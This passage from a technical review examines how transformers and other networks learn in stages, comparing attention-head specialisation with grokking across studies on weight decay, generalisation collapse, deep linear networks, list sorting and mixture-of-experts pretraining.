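Verma also compared the heads' output vectors, which is more direct evidence. At 24 checkpoints in each of three runs, a clustering method grouped a model's 32 heads by these vectors. The models started with between 8 and 15 groups. In one run, the number fell to 4 at epoch 160 and later reached 24. In another, it stayed between 9 and 12 early on and later reached 20. The third run had no clear pattern. The heads clearly became more similar and then more different in only one run, so this evidence is suggestive but weak.

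The later divergence also needs a baseline. Models that learned real addition with very narrow heads (two dimensions each) had only a slightly larger entropy spread than models trained on random labels. The spread grew with head width and levelled off at about 16 dimensions. Its size therefore depends partly on what the heads can do, so it is a poor measure of how far they have divided the task.

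Whether a model grokked depended largely on weight decay. From 210 runs, Verma estimates the threshold for grokking at 0.0158, with a 95% interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Well below it, almost no model grokked. Between 0.1 and 2, at least 90% did, and the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At a weight decay of 10, all the heads had identical attention patterns and the models failed to generalise. A model with 85 million weights, about a hundred times as many as the main one, failed in the same way at a weight decay of 1. Attention heads can therefore be very similar in a model that will never generalise, as well as in one that is about to.

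The threshold depends on the length of training, not just on the task. Weaker weight decay slows grokking, so some of the runs that failed might have grokked with more training. In Verma's approximate formula, doubling the length of training halves the threshold.

Verma then repeated the experiment with three architectures that have no attention heads: a feedforward network, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory) and Mamba (a newer design that also keeps a running state). Verma trained each one 70 times in total, for 10,000 epochs per run, across seven strengths of weight decay. The transformer figures come from runs of the same length on four arithmetic operations.

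| Architecture | Runs that grokked | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 13 of 70 | 0.051 |
| LSTM | 22 of 70 | 0.037 |
| Mamba | 46 of 70 | 0.014 |
| Transformer, 19 million weights | 82 of 140 | 0.013 |
| Transformer, 0.8 million weights | 102 of 140 | 0.008 |

The models differ in size as well as design, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of attention. It does show that grokking can happen without any heads to specialise. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that it can also happen in linear regression with weight decay. The model fits its training data early, generalises poorly for a long time, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small test error.

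### Re-initialising two heads

Grokking might still depend on head specialisation in transformers that do have heads. To test for a causal link, Verma trained models at two weight decay strengths, 0.015 and 0.05, with ten seeds at each. One group trained normally. In another, Verma replaced the weights of two of the eight heads with random ones partway through training. In a control group, Verma instead limited the overall size of the weights at the same point.

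Replacing the heads lowered the peak entropy spread by 0.038 on average. The reduction was 0.055 at the higher weight decay and 0.021 at the lower one, where it was not statistically significant. Limiting the weights lowered the peak by 0.017, but the interval just included zero. Every model grokked except one in the control group, which Verma excluded after a numerical failure, and final test accuracy did not change.

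The interpretation of this result depends on whether the replacement came before or after grokking. Verma calls the runs with a weight decay of 0.05 "post-transition", meaning that their weight decay is above the threshold, not that they had already grokked. The replacement took place when each seed's entropy spread peaked, typically between iterations 1,000 and 2,000, but Verma does not say when these runs grokked.

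The other results suggest that the heads were replaced before the models grokked. Models took 1,090 epochs to grok at a weight decay of 0.1, and Verma's fitted curve gives about 2,200 epochs at 0.05. An epoch contains nine or ten updates, so iteration 2,000 comes before 2,200 epochs whether an iteration means an update or a whole epoch. Replacing the heads also changed the time of grokking by 377 iterations on average, with a standard deviation of 1,282. The average is not significant, but some of the individual changes were large. Two runs with the same seed should be almost identical until the heads are replaced, so the replacement could hardly have changed the grokking time of a model that had already grokked. Many of the models had therefore probably not grokked yet.

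If so, the experiment shows that a model can lose two partly trained heads and still grok. It does not test whether the divergence after grokking matters. It also casts some doubt on the proposed sequence, because the entropy spread peaked before grokking in these runs but long after it in the main run, at about epoch 10,500. A better test would replace heads at epoch 3,000 in the main setting, then check whether test accuracy drops and whether the new heads take over the old roles.

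The measurement is also unclear, because replacing heads at the peak cannot lower a peak that the model has already reached. Presumably, either the comparison covers only the values after the intervention or the timing came from earlier runs.

### When generalisation does not last

Verma trained 20 models for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four strengths of weight decay. Four models lost their ability to generalise: none at 0.1, one at 0.5, two at 1 and one at 2. This is weak evidence that strong weight decay makes this failure more likely. If weight decay had no effect, all four failures would still fall among the 15 models with weight decay above 0.1 about 28% of the time.

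In the main run, the heads twice became alike and then diverged. Test accuracy then fell to 46% while similarity returned to 0.99, close to its value when the model grokked. Verma also tested whether measurements at epoch 1,000 could predict which models would keep generalising. The best classifier ranked a pair of runs correctly about 80% of the time, below the 85% Verma had set in advance as the standard for a useful predictor. Weight decay and the size of the weights helped it more than either head measure did.

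Prakash and Martin call this kind of loss anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). Unlike the loss that Varma and colleagues produced by cutting the training set, it occurs while the data stay the same. Prakash and Martin found it in a network that classifies handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), they added a third example, an eight-layer language model that had to combine pairs of facts.

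In all three, test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. The digit classifier, trained without weight decay, peaked after about a million steps and had dropped to about 50% after ten million. The addition model fell from 97% to 68% on average. The models still kept much of what they had learned, since guessing would give 10% on digits and less than 1% on addition modulo 113. The abstract of the earlier paper nevertheless describes the fall as a return to chance.

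To see what had changed inside the models, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is the number of rows. If the entries behave like independent random numbers, random matrix theory gives an upper limit for these eigenvalues. For a large square matrix whose entries have variance 1, the limit is 4. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the entries, so an eigenvalue well above the limit means that the values themselves are unusual. Prakash and Martin call such an eigenvalue a correlation trap. A few extremely large weights can cause one.

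The researchers found no traps before or during grokking, and an average of almost five per matrix in the addition model after its accuracy had fallen. They then continued training the digit classifier from a test accuracy of 50.3%. Accuracy reached only 50.8% with ordinary training, but 64.5% when they repeatedly removed the traps. When they shrank the largest weights instead, it reached 58.9%, so more than half of the gain may come from reducing extreme weights.

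Verma's models probably did not fail for the same reason. In the digit classifier, even a weight decay of 0.01 made the decline much milder, whereas Verma's failures all occurred at 0.5 or above. Both could be true if too little weight decay allows extreme weights to grow and too much erodes the solution. Verma also tracked α, an exponent that describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. Prakash and Martin use it as a secondary warning sign. In the digit classifier, α averaged 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the decline. In Verma's main run, α had fallen from 2.07 to 1.39 by epoch 500 and stayed low while the model generalised well.

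The digit classifier has no attention heads but can still lose generalisation, so this loss doesn't require heads to become alike. The high similarity between heads at the end of Verma's main run may be one symptom of a more general deterioration.

### Is specialisation a mild form of grokking?

Some researchers see the emergence of specialised heads as a mild form of grokking, and the two do have something in common. Barez and colleagues point out that induction heads form within a short period, during which a model's ability to learn from its context improves sharply. The weights of the induction circuit start to fit together well before that, much as the rotation circuit in modular addition forms before test accuracy rises.

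However, the analogy leaves out the delay that defines grokking. A language model that rarely sees the same passage twice has little opportunity to memorise it first, so when its induction heads form, its predictions improve on training text and new text together.

Nanda and colleagues argue that abrupt changes are common in training, and that an abrupt change becomes grokking when the training data are limited and the model is regularised, for example with weight decay. On this view, head specialisation and grokking can involve the same kind of abrupt change, but only grokking also involves a memorised solution that hides the change.

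They also speculate that abrupt changes occur in any circuit whose parts are useful only in combination. For example, a previous-token head helps an induction circuit only if an induction head reads its output, and the induction head needs that output to work. Training therefore does little to develop either head until the other has started to form. The two-weight loss ½(1 − ab)² presents the same obstacle.

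That cannot be the only cause of plateaus. In the single-location model, each head learns only one vector, so no second component has to develop alongside it, but there is still a plateau before the heads split.

If the proposal is right, restricting the data in a task with an abrupt change should produce grokking. Yüksel and colleagues used small training sets, on which the best models relied on only the most important positions. To test for grokking, one would keep training far beyond that point, with weight decay, and see whether the missing stages eventually appeared.

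### A plateau without memorisation

Gopalani and Hu studied abrupt learning in a setting that rules out memorisation. Their model received 16 numbers and had to output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that begins 3, 5, 16, the correct output begins 3, 8, 4. They trained it on 256 new sequences at every step, without weight decay. Training loss and test loss were practically the same throughout, but both plateaued before dropping suddenly.

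The model was learning during the plateau. It soon got the first output right, which only requires copying. For the remaining outputs, it tended to repeat the same number. After about 50 steps, around 80% of its outputs equalled the next one, and its internal vectors at different output positions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither was true before training, so the early updates caused both.

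These parallel vectors resemble a shared phase, but they belong to different positions in the sequence rather than to different heads. The main model had only one head. Abrupt learning therefore requires neither a memorised solution nor several heads that must separate.

The researchers measured the share of attention that went to the correct positions. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. To test whether attention was holding the model back, they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant. A factor of 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it.

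Learning where to attend was the slow part of training. When models started with the correct embeddings and query and key matrices, the remaining layers learned quickly, without a significant plateau. Starting with a finished feedforward layer, or with finished embeddings and output weights, did not remove the plateau.

Hidajat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about grokking, but the causes must differ. Their explanation requires the loss to be almost zero, whereas the loss in Gopalani and Hu's model was still high. That model also used attention without the softmax, so the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax could not explain the delay.

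### Fitting first and simplifying later

De Mello Koch and Ghosh argue that double descent and the information bottleneck follow the same sequence of fitting and compression as grokking.

In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again as it grows further. Test error can follow a similar curve as the number of training steps increases.

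The information bottleneck is a principle for judging a network's internal representations. A good representation T keeps what it needs to predict the answer Y and discards the rest of the input X. Formally, it minimises

I(T; X) − βI(T; Y),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much prediction matters. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, two with the answer "yes" and two with the answer "no". A representation that distinguishes all four holds 2 bits about the input. One that distinguishes only the two answers holds 1 bit, and it predicts just as well. Moving from the first to the second is compression.

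To test whether the three phenomena coincide, de Mello Koch and Ghosh trained two-layer transformers without weight decay on modular division and a permutation task. On division, training error was nearly zero by about step 5,000, and the model generalised by about step 100,000. Test error began to fall for the second time between steps 1,000 and 10,000, around when information about the input peaked.

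Part of this agreement is automatic. The researchers plotted test error and test accuracy against training steps, using the first to show double descent and the second to show grokking. Both measure performance on the same test questions, so they are bound to change at similar times. Only the mutual information is a separate measurement, and it is hard to interpret. If a network gives every input a slightly different internal vector, each vector identifies its input exactly, however similar the vectors are. Any measured compression then depends on how coarsely the vectors are grouped.

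On the permutation task, information about the input began to fall at around step 100,000, when the model started to generalise. If the model had fitted its training data long before that, as is usual in grokking, then neither fitting nor compression was happening for a long period in between. The two-phase account would not cover that period, which is the one that most needs explaining.

Head specialisation fits this scheme poorly, because the model becomes more complex as its heads separate. In Yüksel and colleagues' Markov chain, the heads together read four positions during the shared phase and twelve at the end. For the model to use all twelve, its internal vectors must carry more information about the input. The training loss also falls at each stage, so the model is still fitting its data. A model that groks, by contrast, has already fitted its training data when it moves to a simpler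 solution.

This difference suggests that weight decay, which favours the later solution in grokking, should if anything hinder specialisation, because heads usually need additional weights to separate.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares head specialisation in the single-location model with grokking in a transformer trained on modular addition with weight decay. These are the clearest cases of the two processes.

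| | Head specialisation | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model see the same data repeatedly? | No, every step uses new sequences | Yes, it trains on a fixed set |
| Do training and test loss separate? | No | Yes, for much of training |
| What holds the plateau? | The heads are nearly identical, so the gradient that would separate them is tiny | The model has memorised the training answers, which leaves little error to learn from |
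| What sets its length? | The size of the initial differences and how fast they grow | Weight decay, learning rate and amount of data |
| What ends it? | The differences become large enough to change the output | The general solution outweighs the memorised one |

Grokking requires repeated data, but head specialisation does not. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same stages of specialisation with reused sequences and with new ones. A team could use this difference to classify an unfamiliar plateau by retraining the model on fresh data at every step. If a delay between training and test performance disappears, memorisation caused it. If the plateau in the training loss remains, it has another cause, which may or may not involve the model's heads.

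The word "plateau" also refers to different quantities in the two cases, so interpreting one requires knowing which curve is flat and how much it could still improve. In the plateau before heads specialise, the training loss is flat but well above the level the model could reach. In grokking, the training loss is already close to its minimum while test accuracy does not improve.

In both head specialisation and grokking, the model may change steadily while its performance stays the same. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that features evolved continuously throughout training in transformers that grokked. They argue that grokking in transformers is more complicated than a switch from lazy to rich training. They also question scaling the model's output, a standard way to control how lazy training is, because in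 their experiments its effect was confounded with those of the learning rate and weight decay.

The comparison does not hold for every model. Some networks grok without weight decay, so something else must end the plateau in those cases. There are also models whose heads specialise without first sharing a pattern. The most reliable difference between the two processes is that in grokking, the model has already fitted its training data before the change.

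### How long each process waits

In the single-location model, the time until the heads split is proportional to log(√D/η), where D is the number of dimensions and η is the initial scale of the weights. If D = 10,000 and η = 1, doubling that time would require raising D to 100 million or reducing η to 0.01. The wait for grokking is much easier to change. If it is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), halving the weight decay would double it.

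Verma's results roughly follow the second rule. Raising weight decay 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2, cut the time to grok by a factor of 13. On this trend, halving the weight decay lengthens that time by a factor of about 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.001 and nine or ten updates per epoch, the product of learning rate, weight decay and number of updates needed to grok is about 1 at a weight decay of 0.1 and 1.6 at a weight decay of 2. Pracher and colleagues found a close median value, 0.92, in a different set of transformers.

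The contrast between a logarithm and a simple proportion can be misleading, because both formulas describe exponential change. A quantity that grows or shrinks at a constant relative rate takes

(1/rate) × log(larger value/smaller value)

to get from one value to the other. For heads, the quantity is the difference between them, which grows. In one explanation of grokking, it is the size of the memorised solution's weights, which shrinks. Verma discusses a law of this form, in which the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the weights' size after memorisation and their size after grokking.

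Head specialisation and grokking both depend on the logarithm of the starting values. The data determine the rate at which heads specialise, whereas the rate of grokking depends largely on weight decay, which the researcher chooses.

Changing the learning rate would not distinguish head specialisation from grokking, because halving it doubles the number of steps in both, provided the steps are small enough for the theory to hold. Weight decay should be a much better test, because strengthening it would delay specialisation but bring grokking forward. Near the point where the heads are about to split, adding a weight decay of strength λ to the single-location model would change the growth rate of their differences from c to about c − λ. If c were 0.5, a weight decay of 0.1 would make the wait before the split about 25% longer, and any value above 0.5 would prevent the split altogether.

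The existing evidence is compatible with this but does not test it well. Verma's heads stayed identical at a weight decay of 10, as expected if decay suppressed differences faster than they grew, but those models also failed to learn the task. Yüksel and colleagues found that removing weight decay barely changed their stages, but the decay may just have been weak compared with the rate at which differences between heads grew. A direct test would train the same transformer with different amounts of weight decay on two versions of a task, one with fresh data and one with a small fixed training set, and record when the heads start to differ and when test accuracy rises.

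## How far the staged pattern holds across tasks and architectures

Networks without attention heads also learn in stages, so stages alone reveal little about heads. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved one such case exactly in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix and then another, with no further processing. Such a network can represent only what a single matrix could, but it learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

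### Two animals and two plants

A small version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network is given an item and has to list its properties. All four items grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals).

The singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. The strongest mode, with s = √7 (about 2.65), describes what the items have in common on average. The next, with s = √3 (about 1.73), separates animals from plants. The last two, each with s = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. These finer modes are weaker than the animal–plant mode because moving and having roots count towards that mode but cancel out in the finer ones.

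One matrix connects each mode to the items and the other connects it to the properties. Each connection grows in proportion to the other, like the two weights in the loss ½(1 − ab)², and also in proportion to s. A mode that starts at a small strength ε therefore takes about

t = (τ/s) log(s/ε)

to reach full strength, where the time constant τ depends on the learning rate. It reaches half strength in about half that time. With ε = 0.001, the common mode is half learned at 1.5τ, the animal–plant mode at 2.2τ and the two finest modes at 3.5τ.

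For a while, the network distinguishes animals from plants but hardly distinguishes the canary from the salmon. The first two modes each add ¼ to its prediction that a salmon can fly, and the canary–salmon mode later subtracts ½, so the prediction rises to about 0.38 before returning to zero. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary errors illusory correlations. A single-matrix network that starts from zero never makes this error, because its modes grow in proportion and the three contributions always cancel.

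The stages depend on the modes having unequal strengths. If each item had ten properties of its own instead of one, the animal–plant mode would have a strength of 3.5 and the finer modes 3.2. These modes would be half learned at 1.2τ and 1.3τ, close enough to look like a single stage. The order can also reverse, because some patterns of similarity between items make a finer distinction the stronger mode.

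### Units that align and units that wait

In this example, the network's internal representations of the items start out alike and then separate. Whether the network's units do the same is a different question, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) address for several architectures in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. In their theory, a unit can be a hidden neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel, which is a small filter that a network applies across its whole input.

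Every resting point of a narrow network provably reappears in a wider one. For example, two units in the wider network can have the same input weights as one original unit and split its output weight between them. Equal units also stay equal under gradient flow, as equal heads do. A wide network can therefore behave for a time like a network with fewer units, and it plateaus when it has learned about as much as the smaller network could.

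During that plateau, the units behave differently depending on the architecture. In linear networks, including convolutional ones, they all align with the same direction. In networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the units' weights become proportional to one another, first along one line and then along two. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, one head grows while the rest stay near zero. All three cases have stages, but in linear attention the heads that stay near zero have not learned a shared pattern.

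The linear units align because of a difference in growth rates. Near the start, every unit's component along a mode grows like exp(st/τ), so the strongest mode soon dominates in all of them. This differs from the single-location model, where the mean signal pushes every head in the same direction from the beginning. When the strongest component has reached a size of about 1, the others are still of order

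ε^(1 − s₂/s₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths and ε is now the size of the initial weights. In the four-item example with ε = 0.001, this is about 0.09. If s₂ were 90% of s₁, it would be about 0.5, and the units would hardly share one direction.

Individual linear units also don't need to specialise after the shared phase. Each can acquire a mixture of the later modes, and rotating the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged if the second matrix compensates.

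Heads in linear attention differ because of their initial weights, whereas directions in a linear network differ because of the data. This suggests that making all signals equally strong would merge the stages in a linear network, but not necessarily in linear attention.

Softmax attention fits neither case. A softmax head with zero query and key weights still averages its inputs, so it cannot be silent in the way the theorem requires. That leaves only one arrangement that the theorem covers, in which heads are exact copies of one another. Yüksel and colleagues' theory assumes heads close to that arrangement, but in Zhang, Saxe and Latham's examples, training visits the other kinds of saddle. The general theory therefore does not establish a shared phase in ordinary transformers.

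Its account of training is also partly heuristic and deals mainly with two-layer networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for deeper ones. With small initial weights, the best direction for leaving the first saddle has one dominant component in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, that component is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16. Zhang, Saxe and Latham point out that the same architectures can learn smoothly if they start from different weights, although some researchers, including Kunin and colleagues, have proposed that saddle-to-saddle learning is universal.

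### Heads that divide up the numbers

List sorting allows a direct comparison of heads in a trained softmax transformer. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a model with one layer, two heads and no feedforward layer to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, the model has to output the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. The researchers multiplied each head's value and output matrices together to see which numbers that head copied.

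The model learned most of the task within the first few hundred steps. The loss and the LLC then levelled off, and the two heads copied partly overlapping ranges of numbers. Later each head copied separate ranges, and the loss fell again.

This is good evidence for a shared phase because it shows what the heads copy as well as where they attend. But the overlap was partial, and the researchers drew the boundaries between stages partly by eye. They note that the peaks and troughs of the LLC alone would not have revealed an overlapping stage. One variant, with weight decay but without layer normalisation, had no such stage.

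The LLC fell when the heads divided the numbers between them, so the model became simpler as it specialised. In Yüksel and colleagues' Markov chain, by contrast, the model uses more of the input once its heads separate. Specialisation can therefore add a new ability or remove duplicated work, and it does not always make a model more complex.

The heads divided the numbers with or without weight decay, but less cleanly without it. This fits poorly with the single-location model's prediction that weight decay should delay specialisation, but does not refute it, because the comparison concerns how cleanly the heads separated rather than how soon.

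Whether the heads divided the numbers depended on the data. In the main dataset, neighbouring numbers in a sorted list were 4.7 apart on average. When the researchers reduced this to 2.2, the heads first split the numbers, but one head's share then shrank to nothing, and that head ended up slightly suppressing the numbers the other head copied. Removing this head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss a little.

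The outcome also depended on how much the gaps varied. Among datasets with similar average gaps, those with the least variation left one head almost inactive, those with more produced a suppressing head, and those with the most led the heads to split the numbers between them. A model that had split the numbers switched to suppression when training continued on the smaller gaps, and returning to the original data did not reverse the change. Two heads that share a pattern early in training may therefore never share the work equally.

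### Clusters first, answers second

Two-stage learning can also involve a single attention pattern. In sparse modular addition, the model receives 12 numbers and must add the first five and ignore the rest. In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) trained a transformer with two-dimensional internal vectors on this task so they could plot everything it did.

If the numbers are all 0 or 1 and the modulus is 2, there are 32 possible sequences for the first five numbers. Only the count of ones matters, so an efficient model can group these sequences into six clusters. In one run, the vectors had no clear structure at epoch 244 but had formed clusters by epoch 260, just after the loss dropped. The loss dropped again between epochs 340 and 365, when the feedforward layer learned the correct answer for each cluster.

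The first drop in the loss followed a sudden rearrangement of the weights. During the second, the feedforward weights changed at a steady rate, although the model's answers changed quickly. The number of drops therefore doesn't show how many sudden changes happened inside the model. The model has only one query vector, so it doesn't have multiple heads that could share a pattern or separate.

The loss also spiked in some runs. One cause was normalisation, which divides a vector by its length, so a small change to a short vector can have a large effect. Subtracting 0.02 from the first coordinate of (0.01, 0) reverses the vector's direction, while the same change leaves the direction of (1, 0) unchanged. The other cause was large weights in a feedforward layer. The layer's boundary between two answers could then lie so close to a cluster that a tiny shift changed the answer. The loss usually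 recovered quickly, so these spikes are brief instabilities and don't mark the start of a new phase.

Odonnat and colleagues suggest that the early plateau is a saddle. They also prove that the gradient has an upper limit, which shrinks as predictions improve. This helps explain why the loss changes more slowly late in training, but it cannot explain the early plateau, when predictions are poor and the limit is high.

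### An early solution that uses one direction

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found two successive solutions in a ten-layer transformer trained on in-context regression with ten-dimensional inputs x. The task vectors w had length 1 and lay within an angle φ of a fixed vector v, so the tasks were all similar when φ was small.

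With φ at 45°, the model's training loss soon matched that of a second transformer whose inputs contained only the component along v. The model therefore seems to have used only one of the ten input directions at first. Later it learned to use the others, and its loss fell below that of the second transformer.

The average task makes such a solution available. For φ = 45°, the average of w is about 0.76v. A model that ignored its examples and always answered 0.76 v·x would account for about 58% of the variance in the answers, while one that computed w's exact component along v would account for about 59%. These two solutions have nearly the same loss, so what the model learns first may simply be the average task, which Hoogland and colleagues' regression models also learned early when trained on a limited set of vectors.

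The average task would account for only about 7% of the variance at φ = 90° and none at 180°, so the first stage should fade as the range of tasks widens. Goddard and colleagues describe the two stages only for small φ, which is consistent with this prediction, but they do not report measuring how the first stage changes with φ.

They use the word "specialised" differently, to describe a whole model that does well only on tasks like those in training. They did not examine whether the heads were alike. They found that models trained with φ above about 120° generalised to all directions, but that result comes from comparing finished models, not stages of one run. Grokking would not explain the two stages either, because the model received a new task vector with every sequence.

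### Two apparent counterexamples

*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) reports that attention became structured early in training on sequences from artificial grammars. Such a grammar generates a sequence by repeatedly expanding one symbol into several, which gives the sequence a hidden tree. Liu's specialisation score measures how much a layer's attention depends on the tokens' places in that tree.

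The score rose from about 0.1 at the start to between 0.5 and 0.6 by step 5,000. It then stayed roughly level until about step 15,000 and changed only gradually up to step 35,000. This is a clear case of specialisation developing without a long shared phase first.

However, the score averages over all layers and heads, so it would rise just as much if every head learned the same tree-sensitive pattern. It shows that attention has acquired structure, but not whether the heads differ. A shared phase could have occurred while the score was rising, and detecting it would require comparing the four heads within each layer at several checkpoints before step 5,000.

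The differences Liu found between layers need another explanation in any case, because layers are not interchangeable. Composition happened mostly in the first layer of models that read from left to right, and mostly in the last layer of models that could see the whole sequence. Liu also found that the score rose before the models did well on new sequences. This resembles the early formation of the rotation circuit in grokking, but without an intervention it does not show that the specialised layers caused the generalisation.

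A second study, Han and Ghoshdastidar's *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), found a delay between two components of a model with one head. The model has to decide whether a word contains a particular symbol. It multiplies the attention on each symbol by that symbol's output weight, adds up the products and subtracts 1. A positive total means that the symbol is present.

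Suppose the output weight is 2 for the target symbol and 0 for the others. In a ten-letter word that contains the target once, uniform attention gives the target a weight of 0.1, and the answer is −0.8, which is wrong. Raising the target's attention score by 5 increases its weight to 0.94 and the answer to 0.89. A larger output weight would also correct this word, but the model would fail again on a longer one, so it has to learn both the attention scores and the output weights.

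If the output weights are all equal, moving attention between symbols changes nothing, so attention has no gradient until the output weights differ. In ordinary training, the output weights separated first. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that updating the output weights once, then attention once, and then training the output weights further can solve the task. Updating attention once from an even start and then training only the output weights cannot solve it for every possible target.

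The same obstacle affects the heads in Yüksel and colleagues' regression model. If the symbol-finding model has several heads that all start at zero, they share one pattern throughout training. This doesn't hurt performance, because the task has only one pattern to learn.

### Image models and a recurrent transformer

Larger classifiers also learn broad structure before fine distinctions. *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks* describes 55 training runs across three architecture families and two datasets. Features useful for the whole task emerged first, then groupings of related classes, and finally distinctions between individual classes. The deep linear theory predicts this order when broad distinctions are statistically stronger.

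The same study also intervened in training. Corrupting the boundaries between groups of classes impaired the later learning of individual classes, while a curriculum that taught the groups first reduced the study's measure of the cost of differentiation 6.7-fold. These results are more direct evidence than the timing of the Pythia scaffold that later learning depends on early structure. But corrupting the groups also degrades information useful for learning the individual classes, so a fair test compares it with an equal amount of corruption inside the groups. The scaffold also consists of features, so the result does not show that any units were once alike.

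*Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning (2026)* uses "scaffold" in yet another sense, for the few directions in which a model's representations of a fixed set of images change early on. The models are two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches without attention. They learn several tasks in turn, starting from pretrained weights, so any shared phase in the original training would already be over.

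A recurrent transformer is a different kind of test, because one set of weights has to perform two roles. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) repeatedly applied the same four-layer transformer to two internal states to solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. They added the puzzle to the update of only one state. After training, the state that received the puzzle left some cells undecided and kept revising them, while the other always contained a complete proposed solution.

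When both updates received the puzzle, this division nearly disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku fell from about 59% to 51.5%. Adding a separate token that identified the state raised accuracy from 52% to 58%, even though both updates still received the puzzle. On mazes, treating the states differently helped less, and only one of 12 comparisons was statistically significant.

Small random differences between weights cannot explain these roles, since both updates use the same weights. The transformer needs a signal that identifies which state it is updating. Even in the symmetric version, it updated one state twice as often as the other and produced its answer from only one of them, but these differences were apparently not enough. All these results come from trained models, so they do not show whether the two roles were the same earlier in training.

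### Memorisation and experts in language-model pretraining

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several feedforward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Swapping two experts, together with the router's weights for them, leaves the output unchanged. Experts therefore have the same permutation symmetry as attention heads and could in principle learn shared structure before specialising.

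*Grokking in LLM Pretraining? (2025)* followed the routes that inputs took through such a model with 7 billion parameters. It reports that generalisation can emerge well after the model has memorised its data, and that the routes became more similar and more consistent during this transition. But similar routes do not mean similar experts, since every input could pass through the same two experts even if those experts did different things. To detect a shared phase, researchers would have to compare the experts' weights or outputs from the start of training.

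The reported delay is the closest match to grokking in language-model pretraining. It suggests that large models can memorise some text before they generalise from it, even though they see little of their data more than once. Verma's results with feedforward, LSTM and Mamba models showed that late generalisation does not require attention heads, so there is no architectural reason to rule it out here.

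It is less certain that the cause is the same. During pretraining, unlike in modular addition, the model keeps seeing new text throughout the delay, and that text might supply what it needs to generalise. The comparison also requires testing the model on new examples of the same kind as the memorised ones, because a later gain on a different test could reflect other things the model has learned.

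One could separate these explanations by saving a checkpoint soon after the model has memorised a group of examples and training two copies from it, one only on data the model has already seen and the other on new text as before. If both copies generalised late, the delay would closely resemble grokking. If only the copy given new text did, the model probably needed more information to generalise.

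### Which conditions have researchers tested?

The theory of head specialisation requires interchangeable parts that start out slightly different, and unequal signals produce separate stages. Grokking instead requires training repeatedly on the same data. The table sorts the cases by what changes and whether interchangeable parts could explain the change.

| Case | Earlier | Later | Could interchangeable parts explain it? |
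|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | Broad distinctions | Fine distinctions | Not needed for the order, which comes from the data |
| List sorting | Heads copy overlapping ranges | Heads copy separate ranges | Yes |
| Sparse modular addition | Inputs form clusters | Clusters get the right answers | No, there is only one attention pattern |
| In-context regression | Model uses one input direction | Model uses all directions | Unknown, no comparison of heads |
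| Artificial grammars | Attention follows the tree | Gradual refinement | Unknown, the score averages over heads |
| Finding a symbol | Output weights | Attention | No, there is only one head |
| Shared recurrent transformer | Not measured | Two states with different roles | No, both roles use the same weights |
| Mixture of experts | Memorisation | Generalisation | Unknown, no comparison of experts |

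Of the new cases here, only list sorting visibly shows interchangeable heads overlapping and then separating, and even there the role of symmetry is inferred. When Urdshals and Urdshals used three or four heads, two still divided the numbers between them, and the others copied or suppressed the whole range. Starting the two heads with separate ranges would test the role of symmetry directly. If the overlapping stage occurs because the heads start out nearly equal, it should then disappear.

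The effect of unequal signals is better supported. In deep linear networks it follows from an exact solution, and Yüksel and colleagues tested it directly in a transformer, where making the signals more equal blurred the stages. The list-sorting experiments also changed the data by varying the gaps between numbers, but these gaps affect how precisely attention has to distinguish neighbours. They don't measure two competing signals, so the results provide little evidence about this condition.

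The linear theory requires small initial weights, which can be unrelated from one unit to the next, whereas Yüksel and colleagues' theorem requires small initial differences. They varied the size of these differences for attention in a small transformer. It is only an inference that either condition plays a role in list sorting or the grammars. In sparse modular addition, the final attention patterns resembled the initial ones, so the starting weights can influence the solution even when training passes through clear stages.

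Several of these cases show that stages do not require reused data. Goddard and colleagues drew a new task for every sequence, and Han and Ghoshdastidar's main theorems concern the average loss over all possible words. The list-sorting model reused a fixed set of 150,000 lists, but its training and validation losses did not differ. Whether reused data matters for the mixture-of-experts model remains untested.
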